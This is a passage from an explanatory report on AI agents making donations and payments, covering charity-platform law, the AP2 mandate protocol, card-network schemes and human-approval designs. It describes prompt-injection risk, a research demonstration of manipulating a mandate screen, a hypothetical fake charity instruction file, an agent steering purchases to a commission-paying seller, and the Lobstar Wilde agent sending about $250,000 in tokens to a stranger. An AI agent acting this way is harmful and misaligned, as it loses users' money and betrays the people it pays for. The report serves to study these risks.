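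Under the regulations, the ban on diverting or misusing gifts also covers borrowing from them, even if the platform later repays the money.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Send the donor a tax receipt | 5 business days after the gift |
| Pay a charity that consented to the listing | 30 days after the end of the month of the gift |
| Pay a charity that did not consent | 45 days after the end of the month of the gift |
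| Tell the donor that the charity is ineligible | 30 days after the platform decides this |
| Donor recommends another charity | 30 days from the notice |
| Pay the replacement charity | 30 days after the donor's deadline |
| Let the donor find out where the money went | 15 business days after the platform sends it |

If the charity cannot receive the gift, the donor gets the first chance to name a replacement. If the donor does not answer in time or names an ineligible charity, the platform chooses. This rule goes further than the PayPal settlement, which required the fund only to notify donors of a redirection.

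The process can be slow. Suppose a user gives on 20 November to fund Thanksgiving dinners at a food bank that has not consented to the listing. The platform has until 14 January to pay the food bank or decide that it is ineligible. If the platform uses all the time the law allows at each step, it notifies the donor on 13 February, the donor has until 15 March to respond, and the replacement charity gets the money on 14 April, almost five months after the gift.

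### When the rules themselves block a gift

California's protections can also block gifts that both the donor and the charity want. Platforms may raise and send money only for charities in good standing with the state, and a charity can lose that status over late paperwork. World Central Kitchen, which feeds people in disaster areas, lost it in April 2024 because of filing delays, though nobody had accused it of misusing money. It lost millions of dollars in donations while responding to several emergencies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act* (2026).

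California amended the law in September 2026 with a bill that GoFundMe supported. GovBuddy's *AB 2221* (2026) shows that the state must now send a charity a series of written notices, with 60 days to respond to each of the first two, before its registration becomes delinquent. Platforms must also tell donors in advance what will happen to a gift the charity cannot receive. The Franchise Tax Board's *Charitable Fundraising Platforms* (2026) gives the effective date of an earlier version of the bill as 1 January 2027, the usual date for California bills signed in the autumn.

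The amendment relaxes the rules for small gifts, which matters for an agent that rounds up purchases and donates the change. When a shop or website asks for a donation of $10 or less at checkout, it can put everything except the recipient's identity behind a link, provided it has the charity's written consent. It no longer has to let the donor find out whether the money reached the charity. The amendment also directs the Attorney General to write rules letting platforms hold some gifts below a $10 threshold for up to 12 months. An agent that gives 40 cents at a time could make hundreds of gifts in a year and be unable to confirm where they went, though the user may care little about any one of them.

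### The stricter rule for political gifts

Federal election law gives an intermediary much less freedom. It must forward a contribution to the chosen candidate within 10 days and report the original contributor and the intended candidate to both the FEC and the campaign, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. If the contribution passes through the intermediary's account, the report includes the dates it received and forwarded the money. In Washington State, if a candidate refuses an earmarked contribution, the intermediary must return it to the contributor within five business days, according to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission.

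The federal rule serves mainly to enforce contribution limits, since a conduit that could choose the candidate could use other people's money to exceed its own limit. Protecting the donor's choice is a side effect. Charity law could not simply copy the rule, because a donor-advised fund has to own a gift for the donor to deduct it. A political conduit doesn't need to own the money, since political contributions are not tax-deductible.

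That reason does not apply when the food bank has charitable status and has agreed to receive gifts through the platform. The platform can then use a payment processor to pay the food bank directly, as GoFundMe already does for some charities. The donor keeps the deduction, and no fund gains the power to choose another recipient. Regulators could strengthen the donor's position by requiring platforms to offer this route whenever it is available.

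### What an agent can rely on

The rules on handling money protect a user even when an agent makes the gift. The platform still may not divert the gift and must send it by the same deadlines. These legal duties don't guarantee payment, as the charities that used Flipcause found out, but an agent can use the deadlines to decide when to check on a gift and when to complain. It can also check a charity's standing before paying, because California keeps an electronic list of charities that may not operate or solicit and updates it every two weeks.

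The user can choose a replacement charity only if somebody reads the platform's message. If the agent gives an email address that the user never checks, the 30 days will run out and the platform will choose. The agent should either give an address the user reads or watch the inbox and pass the message on. It shouldn't pick the replacement without asking unless the user has told it how to choose.

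The disclosure rules are designed for a person looking at a page. Large type beside the "donate" button helps a hurried human, but may make little difference to an agent that reads the page as text. The agent is more likely to miss information behind a link it doesn't open, and California allows platforms to put important terms behind links. The PayPal settlement's stricter standard would help because it requires the disclosures to be on a page that every donor opens. Neither standard helps much if the agent sends the payment through a software interface and never loads the page. California requires the disclosures "before a person can complete a donation", but the statute does not address whether showing them to a person's software is enough. It is safer for the agent to pass the disclosures on to the user.

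Even so, the rules make it more likely that the information exists where an agent can find it. A notice that the charity has not consented is especially useful, because the agent can learn from it that the charity may never have checked the page, that the money may take longer to arrive, and that a stated purpose may not be binding. These are further reasons for the agent to suggest the charity's own donation page.

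The company that makes the agent may also have duties. California's definition of a platform covers any internet service that lists charities by name to receive donations from its users. An agent that only fills in a food bank's own form at the user's request probably falls outside that definition. But if a user asks where to give, and the agent suggests three food banks and takes the payment in the chat, its maker looks much more like a donation platform. The company might then have to register with the state, make the disclosures itself, and either get the food banks' consent or tell the user that they have not given it.

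## The view that a signed record of the user's instruction is enough

Charity rules try to ensure that a donor knows where a gift will go, while the payments industry is more concerned with proving what the user agreed to. It does this with a signed mandate, a record of the user's instruction that is unrelated to a bank's direct debit mandate. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and any later change to the mandate makes the signature invalid.

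When a customer taps a card or clicks "buy", everyone involved can see what the customer chose. Writing for Mastercard, Fourez (2026) argues in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that an agent hides this moment, so trust in the agent "must be proven". If a purchase goes wrong, the user, the seller and the bank can all consult the same signed record of the user's instruction.

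AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* rejects relying on the agent's language model's interpretation of a request instead of a signed record, because a model can misread the request or invent details about a product. A bank has no good way to check that interpretation, but ordinary software can check whether a $45 payment is under a signed limit of $50 and will get the same result every time.

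Existing logins don't carry such limits. Fortune (2026) describes a user who connected an agent to a shop weeks ago and now tells it to search but not buy. The agent may still hold an access token that works at the checkout. The shop sees a valid token and completes the sale, because the instruction not to buy never left the agent company's systems. A mandate would let the shop check the purchase against the user's instruction.

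### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. It has contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passkeys, where two working groups are turning it into a standard. Older AP2 documentation describes "intent" and "cart" mandates, which version 0.2 no longer uses.

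The protocol divides the work of a payment into five roles, and one company can fill several of them.

| Role | Job | May a language model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Fills the cart and makes the payment | Yes |
| Merchant | Signs the cart and checks that the user allowed it | Yes |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | Checks that the agent may use the card or account, and releases a payment token | Yes |
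| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the token belongs to this cart, and takes the payment | Yes |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what they are about to authorise, and obtains consent | No |

For a donation, the merchant could be the charity, a donation platform or a fund. The trusted surface is a screen run by ordinary software, perhaps in a wallet app or a separate part of the agent's own app. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text manipulates the agent that reads it, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. Even a merchant or wallet that uses a language model must check the mandates with ordinary code.

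There are two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much to pay, to whom and from which account, and goes to the credential provider, the processor and any card network involved. Either kind can be closed, meaning it authorises one finished transaction, or open, meaning it sets limits for a transaction the agent has yet to arrange.

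A hash, a short string computed from a file, ties the payment to the cart. Even a small change to the file produces a different hash. The merchant signs the final cart, and a hash of that signed cart goes into both closed mandates. If somebody changes the cart or tries to use the payment for another purchase, the hashes no longer match and the payment fails.

When the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

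1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs it.
2. The agent drafts both closed mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows them to the user, who approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. It then signs them.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the cart and passes the token to its processor.
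6. The processor checks that the token matches the cart and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

When the user will be away, the agent first repeats back what it thinks it should buy. The user then approves open mandates that contain the limits and the agent's public key. Later, the agent finds a suitable cart, signs the closed mandates with its own key, and presents them with the open ones. The merchant and the payment companies check the transaction against the limits, and they must treat any limit their software doesn't recognise as failed. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the user's request can require the user to come back and approve the final cart.

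The signature on a mandate may not be the user's, because AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign it after the company's trusted surface has obtained the user's consent. This is easier to set up, because the user needs no digital credential from a bank or wallet. But if the user later disputes the payment with that company, the mandate is only the company's statement of what the user approved.

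### The limits an open mandate can carry

An open checkout mandate can restrict a purchase to a list of allowed merchants and a list of allowed items, which the merchant matches by product code. For example, the user might ask for one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks. A cart with both the red and the blue shoes would fail, and so would a cart with shoes but no socks.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* page defines eight limits for payments:

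- **Allowed Payees** lists the merchants that may receive the payment.
- **Amount Range** sets a maximum for each payment and, optionally, a minimum.
- **Agent Recurrence** sets how often the agent may reuse the mandate and, optionally, how many times.
- **Budget** caps the total over all the payments.
- **Execution Date** sets the earliest and latest dates for a payment.
- **Allowed Payment Instruments** lists the cards or accounts the agent may use.
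- **Allowed Payment Initiation Service Providers** lists the companies that may start a bank transfer for the user.
- **Reference** ties the payment mandate to a particular open checkout mandate.

An open payment mandate must include Reference, but the other seven limits are optional. If a mandate has no limit on payees, the other checks can succeed whoever receives the money. If it lists allowed payees, the payee in the closed mandate must be on that list, where each entry has an identifier, a name and optionally a website. An open mandate can also name a single payee, because the agent can't change any value the open mandate has fixed.

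### A mandate for $50 a month

Suppose a user tells an agent to give "up to $50 a month to the food bank" and won't be there to approve each gift. The instruction fits into three of the limits.

| The user's words | Limit in the mandate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "up to $50" | Amount Range: maximum 5,000 cents, no minimum | How much of the payment goes on tips and fees |
| "a month" | Agent Recurrence: monthly, at most 12 times | When the food bank receives the money |
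| "to the food bank" | Allowed Payees: the food bank only | What the food bank does with the money |

AP2 is inconsistent about the units of the maximum amount. It defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. A wallet that read a maximum of 5,000 cents as 5,000 dollars would allow payments up to 100 times the intended limit.

The monthly limit permits one payment a month, so if the user wanted several small gifts that add up to $50, it would block the second. The agent could instead ask for permission to pay on demand, with a maximum of $50 per payment and a budget of $600 for the year. But the budget doesn't reset each month, so the agent could make twelve $50 payments in January. None of the eight limits caps the total of several payments in a month.

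It is also unclear how the cart would repeat. AP2 defines a recurrence limit for payment mandates but none for checkout mandates, and it does not let an agent split one list of allowed items across several checkouts.

The payee limit matters most here. Suppose the agent finds the food bank on a donation platform where the legal recipient is a fund, and the food bank's name appears only in a note. If the mandate allows only the food bank, a payment that names the fund as payee fails. If the mandate lists the fund or has no payee limit, the payment passes. The note makes no difference, because a payment mandate has no field for a note, a purpose or a final beneficiary.

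An honest agent could easily list the fund in the mandate it drafts, because the fund is the correct payee for that donation page. The user would then see an unfamiliar name on the trusted surface and might approve it, assuming it belongs to the food bank's payment company. The signed record would be accurate even though the user had misunderstood the gift.

A platform might also put the food bank's name in the payee field while the money goes to the fund. This entry would be false, because AP2 defines the payee as the merchant receiving the payment. But the limit only compares the entry with the list, so it would not expose the error.

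The cart can include more detail than the payment. A platform could sell an item called "donation to the food bank" with its own item code, and the user's checkout mandate could permit only that item. One weakness is that the merchant, which checks the cart against the mandate, is the fund or its platform. Another is that the item would be a recommendation to the fund, which could still choose another charity. The merchant's signature on the cart would still preserve proof of what the platform offered at the time.

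A list of allowed items can also stop an unwanted platform tip, but only if the platform adds the tip to the cart as a separate item. The merchant must then reject the cart because it contains something the user didn't permit. If the platform includes the tip in the total without listing it, only the amount limit applies, and a $40 gift with a $6 tip would pass if the limit is at least $46.

AP2 lets other organisations define new limits, so one of them could define a limit on who finally receives the money. Payment companies that had not adopted it would refuse the payment, which is safer than processing it without checking the limit. For a donor-advised fund, though, the limit could record only the donor's recommendation, because the fund has to keep legal control of the gift.

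### Mastercard's and Visa's versions

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a related draft format developed with Google, builds a chain of signed records. In the first, a bank or wallet links the user to a key on the user's device. That device signs the second, which contains either a final purchase or a set of limits. If the user sets limits, the agent signs a third record when it buys. According to Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 defines how users give and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent provides the evidence of it. Google and Mastercard have contributed both specifications to FIDO.

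Verifiable Intent separates limits that software enforces from descriptions that only give context. Software checks the amount, payee and merchant. The product's name, brand, colour and size are descriptions. A user who wanted to fund the food bank's school-holiday meals could at best add that purpose as a description, and nothing would stop a payment that ignored it.

Mastercard sets the user's signed limits to expire after 24 hours to 30 days. A user making monthly gifts for a year would therefore have to sign about once a month. Some users would find this a nuisance, but it would give them a regular chance to notice a payee they didn't recognise.

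Visa announced a partnership with OpenAI in June 2026 that would let users set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent can pay and require approval for purchases. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, the companies did not yet know what users would see. These limits resemble AP2's. A merchant restriction can keep an agent from paying an unknown fund, but it doesn't control what an approved fund does with the money.

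### How a valid mandate can miss what the user meant

A signature protects a mandate from changes after the user approves it, but it does not protect the process by which the agent arrived at the terms. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap in version 0.2 of AP2. The paper divides a transaction into five phases, considers five ways of setting up the system, and catalogues 48 threats.

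They sorted the threats by what goes wrong:

- In 10, the mandate comes to mean something other than what the user intended.
- In 9, the system credits a decision to the wrong person or company.
- In 13, the system trusts software or a business partner that it shouldn't.
- In 9, the system loses track of which authorisation belongs to which transaction.
- In 7, the records don't show who was responsible.

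Eight of the 48 threats scored in the high band, which starts at 7.0, in at least one setup. To get each score, the researchers averaged a standard rating of technical severity with a rating for agent features such as autonomy and unpredictability. They then multiplied the average by 0.97 because they were assessing demonstrations, not attacks seen in practice. Misleading material that an agent reads before the user signs got 8.3 for severity and 6.5 for agent features, for a final score of 7.2.

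In one demonstration, a user who wanted a camera for no more than $50 approved a mandate that allowed spending up to $80 with any payee. The trusted surface showed the user the higher limit but described it as headroom for the checkout, and the user accepted that explanation. Every signature was valid, and the merchant could charge $80 for the same camera. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a transaction reflects the user's intent when somebody has manipulated the information behind it.

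A similar result can happen without an attacker. The catalogue includes agents that make a mandate too broad by filling in missing limits themselves instead of asking the user. An agent that reads "the food bank" and lists a fund makes much the same kind of mistake.

Marketplaces pose another threat. The mandate may name only the marketplace, while a separate seller sets the terms and delivers the goods. The signed records then identify the marketplace, and the user may not learn who was responsible. A donation platform that passes money to a separate fund could create the same problem.

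The study is good evidence that these failures can happen, but it doesn't show how often they will. The researchers found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine, so they built their own test system, and they scored the threats as if nobody had added any defences. Several of the remedies they propose are simple. The trusted surface should show the exact maximum, state when a mandate has no payee limit, and reject a maximum above the one the user gave.

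The difficulty also arises outside AP2. In *SoK*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) surveyed systems that let agents pay each other over blockchains. The main unsolved problems they list include weak links between payments and the user's intent, and misuse of valid authorisations.

### Valid payments from the wrong plan

A mandate can also fail when the user has approved several possibilities and only one of them is still right. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a finance agent that must make four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves an original recipient and one alternative for each payment, on the condition that at most one recipient changes. The payer later decides to change the recipient of the 12-unit payment, but the payments fall due before the payment system can verify that decision.

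During this gap, the agent holds valid authorisations for all eight possible payments, so the system needs a rule to limit the damage if an attacker controls the agent. The rule could cap the total that can go to alternative recipients, with a cap of at least 12 units so that the payer can still change the largest payment. It could instead let the agent use only one alternative, whatever its size.

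| Payment | Correct recipient | Worst case with a 12-unit cap | Worst case with one change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 units | Alternative | Original (wrong) | Original (wrong) |
| 4 units | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Alternative (wrong) |
| 4 units | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Original |
| 4 units | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Original |
| **Sent to the wrong recipient** | **0** | **24** | **16** |

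With the cap, all 24 units can go to the wrong recipients, even though the payer approved each recipient and amount. The three 4-unit changes total 12, so they fit within the cap. The limit of one change reduces the loss to 16 units.

No rule can reduce the worst case further without blocking a plan the payer approved. The last column of the table is an approved plan in which the recipient of one 4-unit payment changes. Until the system can verify the payer's choice, it can't tell that plan from the right one. More generally, if the payer allows up to *q* changes and each alternative is for the same amount as the original, the lowest achievable worst case is the sum of the 2*q* largest payments (or of all the payments, if there are fewer than 2*q*). Here *q* is 1, so the lowest achievable worst case is 12 + 4 = 16.

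Limiting the number of changes reduces losses more in some batches than in others. In the researchers' larger batches of simulated payments, it reduced the worst-case loss by about 17% compared with the tightest cap on the amount when a quarter of the recipients could change. The reduction was only 2.69% on 760 payment sequences from an existing set of test scenarios, with one change allowed in each. The loss falls to zero if the system can verify the right plan before each payment is due.

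Zheng and colleagues did not test AP2, whose rules against overlapping mandates may prevent the problem in many cases. Their result applies only where several alternatives are valid at once and the system can't yet determine which is right. Such situations occur in ordinary payments. The researchers cite an audit of the City University of New York, which had issued a replacement cheque without first stopping the old one. Somebody cashed the old cheque, and the university never recovered the $544.

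Donors may create similar gaps when they name a backup charity. A user might authorise $50 for the food bank, or for a church pantry if the food bank has closed. Both payments would pass the payee limit. The right choice depends on whether the food bank is still open, and the mandate has no field for that. The agent has to find out, and if it relies on an outdated web page, it could send a valid payment to the wrong charity.

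### Evidence, not judgment

AP2's designers can reply that they never promised to judge what a user meant. The documentation describes mandates as "supporting evidence" that helps card networks work out who is accountable. Both AP2 and Verifiable Intent leave the rules for disputes, including who pays, to others. In a dispute, a card network could compare the mandate with what the user says went wrong.

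The designers also expect agents to make mistakes. According to AP2, the signed limits cap the worst result of an agent's poor choice. This protects the user. Under the food bank mandate, a mistaken or compromised agent could spend at most $600 in a year, provided the payment companies enforce the limits. Under the older arrangement that Fortune describes, the agent might have had a token with no such limit.

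The reply is a reasonable defence of the protocol, but making it means giving up the claim that a signed record is enough. The limits are only as good as the agent's translation of the user's words. If the agent leaves out the payee limit, the worst result is a $600 payment to anybody. Industry descriptions sometimes blur this point. Fourez asks how anyone can know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked", whereas Verifiable Intent provides evidence that the agent stayed within the scope the user delegated. A payment to the fund could be within that scope and still not be what the user asked for.

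The mandates also have no defined field for the user's original request, which is the evidence a donor would most need, and AP2 aims to keep the user's conversation with the agent private from the other parties. If the agent turned "the food bank" into the name of a fund, the mandate would show only the fund. The agent should therefore save the user's words alongside the mandate so somebody can later compare the two.

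The mandate should also list the food bank as the only allowed payee. If the only donation page the agent can find pays a fund instead, the payment will fail, and the agent can ask the user whether to add the fund to the mandate.

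## The view that a person should approve every payment

A signed mandate can let an agent pay while the user is asleep, but most products in use at the end of 2026 require a person's approval. The agent finds the shop or charity, fills in the form and works out the total, and the person confirms the payment before any money moves. Fortune (2026) reported that when Visa announced its partnership with OpenAI in June, Visa expected most agent purchases to work this way at first, with the agent sending the customer a notification to approve.

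The argument for approval is that only the user knows what they meant. An agent might misread the request, open a fraudulent page or pick the wrong donation form, and the payment could still look normal to a bank. The user can catch the mistake by looking at the recipient and the amount, without knowing how the agent went wrong. Checking before the payment matters more for gifts than for most purchases, because a donor usually can't take a gift back.

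### A transfer nobody checked

In February 2026, OpenAI employee Nik Pash gave an experimental trading agent named Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet and told it to turn $50,000 into $1 million, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. A stranger on the social network X asked the agent for 4 SOL (about $300 in cryptocurrency) to pay for his uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent sent him its entire holding of another token, about 52.4 million LOBSTAR.

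SolanaFloor valued the tokens at about $441,000, while DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* put them at about $250,000. Both are paper values. The recipient got only about $40,000 when he sold the tokens because the market was so thin, according to MEXC's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde may have "gifted" $250,000* (2026).

Pash blamed a session reset, which he said had wiped the agent's memory of what it held. MEXC reports another possible cause: the agent misread a figure from the software it was using and sent 52,439,000 tokens instead of the intended 52,439, which were worth about 4 SOL.

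On either explanation, a person who saw "$250,000, your whole balance" beside a request for $300 would almost certainly have stopped the transfer. A screen that showed only the number of tokens might not have helped, because someone who didn't know the token's price could easily approve 52,439,000 of them.

A limit of $500 per transfer would also have prevented the loss, without anyone reviewing the payment. The incident is therefore good evidence for a check outside the agent, but not for a human check in particular. A person, however, can question a payment that is within the limit. If the agent had sent exactly $300, the limit would not have stopped the payment, but Pash could have asked whether the uncle existed.

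### What the user sees, and when

An early test shows that the human check can easily depend on chance. In *I Donated to Sherrod Brown via ChatGPT*, Hodges (2025) describes asking ChatGPT's agent to give $50 to Brown, a Democrat running for the Senate in Ohio. The agent searched for the candidate's website, clicked the $50 button and reached a form for personal details on ActBlue. It then handed control back to Hodges, who checked the form and paid with a single-use card number.

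He writes that the agent might have found the wrong form, set up a recurring gift or entered $500, or that a malicious page might have steered it into giving to Brown's opponent, Jon Husted. He could rule these out because he had looked. But by his account, the agent stopped because the form needed information about him. He suspected that if he had already logged in to an ActBlue account with a saved card, the agent would have charged the card without his help, though he didn't test this.

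OpenAI has since required the pause for payments through its own wallet. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced the wallet on 13 November, with a security check for every purchase. It is initially available to Pro subscribers in the United States through "dots", OpenAI's personal agents. OpenAI's earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, closed in March 2026 after few merchants adopted it, partly because OpenAI charged them 4% of each sale, according to Quartz.

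For every purchase, the user sees what the agent is about to buy, how much it will cost and which saved card will be charged. They approve it with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan, which leaves a record of what they agreed to (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). The card network then issues a token that hides the real card number from both the agent and the seller (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*).

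A fingerprint is good evidence that the user approved the purchase, though not that they read the screen.

Customers of the salad chain Sweetgreen can build an order in ChatGPT or Claude, but they pay in the chain's own app, according to PYMNTS's *Sweetgreen Lets AI Take the Order but Keeps the Checkout* (2026). This is slower than paying in the chat, but customers can check the order on a screen that the agent didn't write.

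The British charity Trussell, which supports a network of food banks, has moved more of the process into the chat. In September 2026, it announced what it called the UK's first donation made entirely through an AI agent. Civil Society's *UK's first donation made entirely through AI agent received by Trussell* explains that the donor can ask an assistant about the charity's work, chooses an amount, and then gives their bank details to set up a direct debit. GoCardless, a company that collects bank payments for businesses, built the system as part of AI live testing run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator.

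Direct debits complicate the view that a person should approve every payment, because the donor approves the arrangement and later payments can follow without another decision. A mistake at the start could therefore repeat every month.

Trussell's head of individual giving, Christianne McKenzie, liked that giving became "a conversation, not just a form to fill out". But a form usually puts the recipient, amount and frequency in one place, while a chat may spread them over several messages, so the donor needs a clear summary at the end. Claire Stanley of the Chartered Institute of Fundraising, a professional body, welcomed easier giving but said donors must know when they are dealing with AI and understand what they are agreeing to.

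### One charity's instructions for agents

Fundraise Up, which makes donation software for charities, has gone further and written instructions for the donor's own agent. Charities that use its "agentic giving" service publish a file that lists their campaigns and the steps for donating. *Nonprofits can now raise more with Agentic Giving from Fundraise Up* (Funk, 2026), published at the launch in September, described an agent that prepares a link to a filled-in form, which the donor completes on the charity's page. Fundraise Up's *Agentic Giving* describes a second route, which lets donors who already use Link, a digital wallet from Stripe, pay without leaving the chat. On both routes, the donor confirms the recipient, amount and frequency before the charge.

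Transforming Cleft's *donation guide for AI agents* (2026) is one of these files. The charity is Canadian and helps children with cleft conditions. Its file sets out nine steps:

1. The agent works out which charity the donor means and what they want to support.
2. It confirms that the charity is Transforming Cleft. If the donor named another charity or was unclear, the agent explains where the money would go and lets them decide.
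3. It matches the donor's purpose to a campaign. If several fit, or the donor gave no purpose, it asks.
4. It offers the campaign's suggested amounts, though the donor can choose another.
5. It drafts a one-time gift, tells the donor the processing fee and asks whether they want to cover it. It can't continue without an answer.
6. It shows a summary and a fixed disclosure, which gives the amount, currency, charity and campaign and explains what the charity will do with the donor's information.
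7. It locks in the details, and the donor approves the payment in their Link wallet.
8. It waits for confirmation that the payment succeeded before reporting that it did. If a payment fails and the donor wants to try again, the agent reuses the same identifying key, which guards against a double charge.
9. It thanks the donor, without making up claims about what the money will achieve.

Much of this procedure would help any donor. The fee question in step 5 settles whether "give $100" means the donor pays $100 or the charity receives $100. The agent in the food bank example never asked it. Step 8 prevents an agent from announcing a gift that didn't happen.

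The check on purpose is weaker than it looks. The file lists four campaigns, all called "You Can Help Transform Cleft With Us", with almost the same description. They differ mainly in currency and suggested amounts. A donor who wanted to pay for operations in a particular country would find no match in the file, and the disclosure would give the campaign's title as if it were a purpose.

One of the four campaigns advises donors outside Canada who want a tax receipt to give through an intermediary, and suggests "the UK fund for Charities". A British donor who took that advice would stop following the nine steps and give to a different organisation, whose terms the file does not describe.

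Fundraise Up generated the file for the charity, so the instructions come from the payee's side. They forbid the agent to use another donation platform while this route is available. That protects the charity from lookalike pages, but a user might have a good reason to give another way, such as already having a donor-advised fund. The agent should treat the file as information about how the charity prefers to receive gifts, and should put the user's instructions first.

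A fraudster could also publish a similar file under a charity's name. An agent that followed it would confirm that name in step 2 and then send the money to the fraudster. Before using the file, the agent should check that its web address belongs to the charity. Transforming Cleft's file passes this check because it is on a subdomain of the charity's main website.

The file also allows only one-time gifts, although Fundraise Up advertises monthly ones and says it is adding features in stages. An agent asked to give $50 a month would have to tell the user that it can't set up monthly gifts this way. If the agent forgot, the user could still notice from the disclosure in step 6, which describes the donation as one-time.

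### The objection that approval defeats the purpose

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who founded the company Integria AI, thinks approval for every purchase won't last and shouldn't. An agent that needs it is "a faster checkout button, not an agent", writes Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*

Approving every payment makes less sense when the payments are very small. A user who rounds up every purchase and donates the change could be asked to approve donations of about 40 cents several times a day, and would probably start approving them without looking. It would make more sense to approve the arrangement once.

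But her main example shows why approval can be useful. A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts an offer from the airline's agent that removes checked bags without notice. Every payment is authorised, and every seller delivers exactly what the agent ordered. A user who saw the dates before paying would probably have caught the wrong weekend, but might well have missed the change to the bags because a payment screen doesn't point out what has been removed.

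Wagman would replace constant approval with richer mandates, which record the user's priorities and the situations in which the agent must ask. Her example is "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". A donor could similarly say, "Don't give through a fund without asking me."

This would spare the user most of the interruptions, but the agent has to recognise when to ask. If it doesn't notice that the payee is a fund, it will pay without asking. Approval for every payment avoids this weakness, provided the screen shows enough for the user to notice the problem themselves.

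OpenAI also expects users to hand over purchases eventually, within limits on spending, categories or time periods, according to Constantin.

### Standing permission with limits

A British pilot tested a version of this on a pizza order. On 27 November 2026, the payments company TrueLayer announced that Papa John's AI agent had paid for an order directly from a customer's bank account. The pilot involved banks including Lloyds and NatWest and ran in the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, a testing programme.

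The customer links a bank account to their Papa John's account and approves the arrangement once, in their banking app. They set spending limits for each merchant or for a period of time, and they can cancel whenever they want. The bank checks every payment and declines any that exceeds the limits. Dina explains in *Papa John's AI agent pays from a bank account* (2026) that these are variable recurring payments, in which one approval covers repeated payments of different amounts.

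The bank enforces the limits, so even a compromised agent can't exceed them. Unlike AP2's limits, they can also cap the monthly total, which would suit a user who wants to give up to $50 a month in several small gifts.

However, the bank doesn't check what the customer is buying, so it would have paid for the wrong pizzas if the price had been right. In the pilot, people checked the order themselves. They told the agent about the occasion and their dietary needs, settled on nine mini margheritas and confirmed the order before the agent requested payment (Faisal, 2026, *An AI Agent Just Bought Nine Pizzas With No Card*). The pilot therefore shows that a bank can enforce limits on an agent's payment, but it didn't test what happens when nobody checks the purchase.

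### Whose name the user approves

A person's approval or a bank's limit protects the user's choice of recipient only if the user can see the payee of record. The published descriptions of these designs include little information about whether the user can see it.

| Design | What the person approves | Is the payee of record visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Gift through ActBlue | The donation form | Hodges checked the form but doesn't mention which committee it named |
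| Trussell direct debit | An amount and a continuing bank payment | Civil Society doesn't describe the confirmation |
| Transforming Cleft's file | A summary in the chat, then the payment in Link | The summary names the charity; the file doesn't specify what Link shows |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The items, total and card | Constantin and Pogorelec don't list the payee among the details reviewed |
| Sweetgreen order | The purchase in the chain's own app | Probably, since the customer pays in the seller's app |
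| Papa John's pilot | Spending limits in the bank's app, then the order | Probably, since limits can apply to a particular merchant |

The omission matters little when somebody buys headphones from a well-known shop, but for a donation it could hide the most important fact, which is who legally receives the money. Suppose an agent uses a wallet to give $100 to the food bank through a page that pays a fund. The screen shows "Donation to the food bank", $100 and the right card. These match the request, so the user approves, and the fund becomes the legal owner of the money.

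Adding the line "Paid to a charitable fund, which may choose another charity" would fix this. The best place for it is the wallet's own screen, because the agent writes the summary in the chat, and an agent under an attacker's control could describe one payment there and submit another. The summary should also use the charity's legal name. Transforming Cleft's public and legal names are the same, but a project with a fiscal sponsor might be known by its own name even though the sponsor receives the gift.

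If a person must approve every payment, each approval should cover only the payment on the screen. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records each approval together with the exact action it permits. Permission to email Alice, for example, doesn't cover an email to somebody else or a changed message. For donations, this rule would require a new approval if the recipient changed between the summary and the payment. It wouldn't help if the user had approved a fund at the start without realising what it was, because the payment would match the record.

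Products could combine approval with standing limits. The agent would ask before the first payment to any new payee of record, and again if the payee or its terms changed. Other payments within the limits could go through without approval. A user who gives to the food bank every month would then decide once, while they can still choose to give directly.

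## The view that the agent owes the user loyalty

A signed mandate proves what the user agreed to, and an approval screen lets the user refuse, but by then the agent has already decided which pages and prices the user will see. Suppose a donation platform pays the agent's maker $3 for every gift. The agent could pass over the food bank's own website in favor of the platform's page, draft an accurate mandate and have the user approve it with a fingerprint. The user would have approved every detail without knowing there was a better way to give.

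Advocates of a duty of loyalty think the agent should work for the user throughout. It should look for the route that serves the user best, check who is behind the payee of record, and report what it finds. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and pays $450 because its company has a deal with that seller. A mandate with a $500 limit would allow the purchase, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer.

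### What a human agent would owe

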